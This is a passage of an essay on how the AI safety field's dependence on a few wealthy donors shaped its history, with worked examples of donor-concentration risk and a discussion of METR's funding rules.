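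Ngo calls it "jumping down the slippery slope" when people decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that their own contribution hardly matters, and then contribute so much that they bring it closer. Ngo's main example is Sam Altman's first email to Musk about OpenAI, in which Altman argued that somebody would build advanced AI anyway.

Others doubt that anyone had a better choice. One reader replied to Ngo that making AI more capable was easier than making it safe, and that any campaign about the importance of AGI would lead some people to race for it. Another thought that Anthropic had done more good alignment research than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place. In *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, a summary of interviews with 17 experts, five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, but Jamie Bernardi, who took part,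 thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm because ChatGPT drew public and government attention.

Ngo rejects this kind of reasoning as a defence. He argues that if two groups help to cause a harm that either could have caused alone, both are responsible. That is a fair point about blame, but estimating the damage still requires guessing what would have happened otherwise, and Google was going to pursue advanced AI whatever MIRI did.

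There is strong evidence that the field's contacts and money reached all three companies early on, but it is much less clear that this happened because the field depended on patrons. MIRI had to convince wealthy technologists that AI would be immensely powerful before they would donate, and some of them saw an investment as well as a danger. A field funded by university grants would have asked them for less. But it would still have published its arguments, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a bestseller endorsed by Bill Gates, would have reached the same people. If even part of the accusation is true, the help these companies received did the most harm. Thiel, by contrast, owes very little of his power as an opponent to MIRI, since he was rich and well connected before he met Yudkowsky.

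### How much several donors would have helped

A charity with several donors is less likely to lose all its donor funding than a charity with one. Suppose each donor has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any given year, and nobody replaces those who go. The chance that a particular donor is still giving after five years is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. A charity with one donor therefore has a 41 per cent chance of losing all its donor funding within five years.

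If five independent donors each pay a fifth of the budget, the charity still loses 41 per cent of it on average. But it loses at least four fifths only if four or five donors leave, which has about a 9.5 per cent chance of happening (5 × 0.41⁴ × 0.59 + 0.41⁵). The charity must get used to smaller losses, though, because the chance that all five stay is only 7 per cent.

| How the charity is funded | Average loss after five years | Chance of losing at least four fifths |
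|---|---|---|
| One donor pays everything | 41% | 41% |
| One pays 80%, four others pay 5% each | 41% | 41% |
| Five equal donors, independent of each other | 41% | 9.5% |
| Five equal donors, about half the risk shared | 41% | 24% |
| Five equal donors, all the risk shared | 41% | 41% |

A group with many donors is still vulnerable if one of them provides nearly all its money. Many groups that Good Ventures supports are in roughly that position.

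Having several donors protects a charity less when they share a risk, even if they give equal amounts. Suppose all five donors hold technology shares, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a crash that stops all of them from giving. Each donor also has a separate risk of leaving of a little over 5 per cent, which keeps his total risk at 10 per cent a year. The charity's chance of losing at least four fifths of its budget over five years then rises from 9.5 to about 24 per cent. If a crash is the only reason donors leave, the charity is no safer with five of them than with one.

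In 2022, FTX collapsed and Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value, so the field's two largest funders cut back in the same month. Today's donors are no more independent, since many of the largest have had money in Anthropic or OpenAI.

Donors can also share an adviser. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. If Coefficient misjudges a group, several of these donors may turn it down at once, even if their fortunes are separate. Coefficient seems aware of this risk, since it has welcomed the independent advice that Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund give donors.

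### Whether anyone else would have paid

Before 2015, AI safety groups had hardly anyone else to ask for money. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) surveyed the field that August and found two institutes, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with annual budgets of about $1 million each, along with a couple of newer organisations. Musk's $10 million pledge to FLI equalled about five years of the two institutes' combined spending.

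Even the institute at Oxford owed its start to a rich technologist. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* reports that a donation from James Martin was the main reason it could be founded. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* says Bostrom had happened to meet Martin, an IT entrepreneur, a few years earlier, and calls the connection a stroke of luck. Oxford set the institute up for only three years at first.

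Most AI researchers dismissed the danger for years afterwards. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When Ngo arrived at DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met there thought even the company's own talk of AGI was eccentric. A national science agency advised by such people would have been very unlikely to fund MIRI in 2005.

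The field might not have done well with governments and the public either. One reader of *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* argued that the early members were right to concentrate on technical work, because they were so bad at politics that they would probably have failed at it. He thought they might even have caused a few more events like the Puerto Rico conference, which he blamed for OpenAI.

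The opposing case is that the field never really tried. Eight of the 17 experts thought it had been too insular, and three thought it had underestimated what public support and policy could achieve. Bernardi attributed this partly to a general mistrust of governments. Holly Elmore of PauseAI suspected that people had hoped for a technical solution because they enjoyed technical work. The interviews were informal and not everyone discussed every subject, so the figures count only the people who raised each complaint, but those people work on the problem themselves.

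The best evidence that academics could have been won over earlier is FLI's 2015 competition. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that Open Philanthropy was "very pleased with the overall quality of the applications". Academics were evidently willing to work on AI safety once they were offered funding. But Musk and Moskovitz funded the competition, which followed a bestselling book and a well-publicised open letter, so it is weak evidence of what universities would have done unprompted in 2008.

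The field made little use of the opening. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how AI safety built a "parallel universe" in which young researchers train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the community. Jacob Hilton, who runs ARC, explained the attraction by saying that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years doesn't want to stand around writing papers. Patrons made this possible because they did not ask for journal articles, but outsiders check less of the work as a result.

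Basing the field in universities might have slowed its growth and would not necessarily have made it more stable. The Future of Humanity Institute reports that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining staff's contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. The institute had lasted nineteen years, longer than Thiel or Musk funded anything in the field. But the faculty was able to end its work much as an unhappy patron could have, and the fundraising freeze prevented even willing donors from helping.

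Relying on governments carries a different risk. Landau-Taylor argues that once officials believe AI is the key to the future, they will fund military research on it, as he says the United States has done with every powerful technology of the past century, rather than regulate it to a halt. Ngo, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, similarly lists the effort to make the US government take AGI much more seriously among the strategies likely to repeat old mistakes. If they are right, courting governments earlier might have strengthened a rival far more powerful than any start-up. Both may be too pessimistic, since governments have also restrained technologies they took seriously, including nuclear weapons.

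The public is the audience the field could most easily have approached sooner. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that a community of technical people raised the alarm before it had built wider support. A contributor to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* describes switching from technical work to outreach in 2022, only months before ChatGPT appeared, because they expected interest in AI to surge soon.

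Ngo thinks that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction attracted more people who could think clearly about the problem than courting famous people did, and it cost almost nothing. It was less useful for raising money, since few of MIRI's larger donors had discovered MIRI through it.

The two cases fit different periods. Up to about 2012, the realistic alternative to Thiel and Tallinn was probably no funding at all, which would have left MIRI as a website and a few volunteers. From 2015 the field had a rich funder, respectable academic applicants and growing press interest. It had seven years before ChatGPT to find other supporters, but used rather little of that time to do so. Relying on a few patrons had become more of a choice by then, so most of the avoidable harm came from those later years.

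### Savings, longer grants and limits on one donor's share

Savings are the simplest protection. Redwood used them to get through a year with almost no income, and ARC used them to repay FTX without cutting its work. But money held in savings isn't funding research, and a donor who thinks AGI is a few years away may not want to pay for a reserve.

Longer grants give a charity time to find another funder, but the protection depends on when the money arrives. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a payment of $22.7 million from Coefficient for October 2026. That is a third of Epoch's three-year grant, so it is probably the first year's instalment. If so, Epoch has a promise for the rest. Only a gift paid in full, like Buterin's to FLI, protects the recipient completely, but it also leaves the donor with no way to object if the recipient uses it badly.

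A charity can also limit the share of its income it takes from any one donor. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want to do this, and Coefficient has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts one to one to encourage it. But suppose Coefficient gives $1 billion of the $1.8 billion that the estimates for 2026 imply. It would then supply 56 per cent of the field's funding, and if one group took a smaller share from Coefficient, another would have to take a larger one. If every group refused to take more than half of its income from Coefficient, Coefficient could give only about $800 million. With a limit of one third, it could give $400 million, and $600 million would go unspent.

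Some effective altruists conclude that large organisations should accept their dependence on a few donors. A group that needs $200,000 a year can find five people to give $40,000 each, but one that needs $20 million would need five people who can give $4 million each, and few can. For a large group, a strict limit on any one donor's share of funding would mostly mean doing less.

Small donors do little to reduce this reliance. A thousand people giving $10,000 each would raise $10 million, 1 per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. They matter far more to a group as small as Lightcone. Public money is a more promising source for the larger groups, but it isn't always independent of the main patron. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that the US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme in a formal partnership with Open Philanthropy.

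As long as the same donors supply all the money, AI safety groups have to compete for it. A group that brings in a new donor makes the field's funding less concentrated without taking money from other groups.

### How METR chose its donors

METR has brought in new donors. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced funding from a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and is based at TED, the nonprofit known for its talks. METR calls this its first funding on an institutional scale. It now also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, alongside AI safety funders such as Longview. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR doesn't say how much each donor gave, so it is hard to tell how evenly they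 share the cost.

METR has not accepted money from AI companies. Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that its earlier rule allowed gifts from individual employees of the laboratories as long as senior decision-makers gave nothing and employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by a frontier AI company's employees. That makes it an exception among AI safety groups, and it rules out donations from Anthropic's founders and staff just as their shares become easier to sell.

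Hiring could prove expensive for METR, because it needs researchers who understand the latest models well enough to question AI companies' safety claims, and the companies want to hire the same people. According to Barnes, the companies' pay has risen so steeply that how many researchers METR can recruit depends partly on how much money it can raise.

METR has not become fully independent of the AI companies either. They give it extensive free use of their models, which it needs for its tests, and they have no legal duty to continue. A company that disliked a report could make the next one harder to write. METR also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes primarily from Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. METR's rule covers people who work for AI companies but not people who own shares in them.

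Other groups may find METR's example hard to follow. Governments and large foundations can easily see why someone should measure what AI systems can do. A group doing the kind of mathematics MIRI used to do would have much more trouble interesting Pew or the British government. If every AI safety group had to attract conventional donors, the field's money would be more secure, but its research might narrow, as Ngo says it did under Open Philanthropy.
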